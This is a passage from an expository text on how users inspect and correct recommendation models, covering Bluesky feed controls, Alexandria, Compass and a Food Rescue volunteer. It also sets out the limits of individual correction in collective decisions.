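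People do seem to care about being able to check and fix a model. *PILOT* (Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan, 2025) had ten people compare three sets of controls for Bluesky feeds, from simple to elaborate. The more elaborate controls did not necessarily feel like more work, and people's experience depended more on whether they could check and fix the results. One Alexandria user, whose reordered feed had filled up with politics, worked out which of their chosen values might be responsible, changed the settings and noticed a big difference.

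But people can correct only what the designers let them correct. Alexandria's users can't add values to the list, and some wanted it to include "queerness" and "cultural values". Neither they nor the users of Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' sliders can bring in posts that the platform never sent to their feed. Compass gets more corrections by asking for them, but it also suggests what users might want, and a user who accepts its suggestions without much thought gains less control than you'd expect from the number of changes.

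Even with these limits, people have considerably more say over a personal feed than they had before. But in a collective decision, a person who corrects their own model changes only one vote among many. A Food Rescue volunteer could retrain her model to give less weight to travel time, but if she thinks the charity shouldn't let models vote at all, she can't express that through her model.
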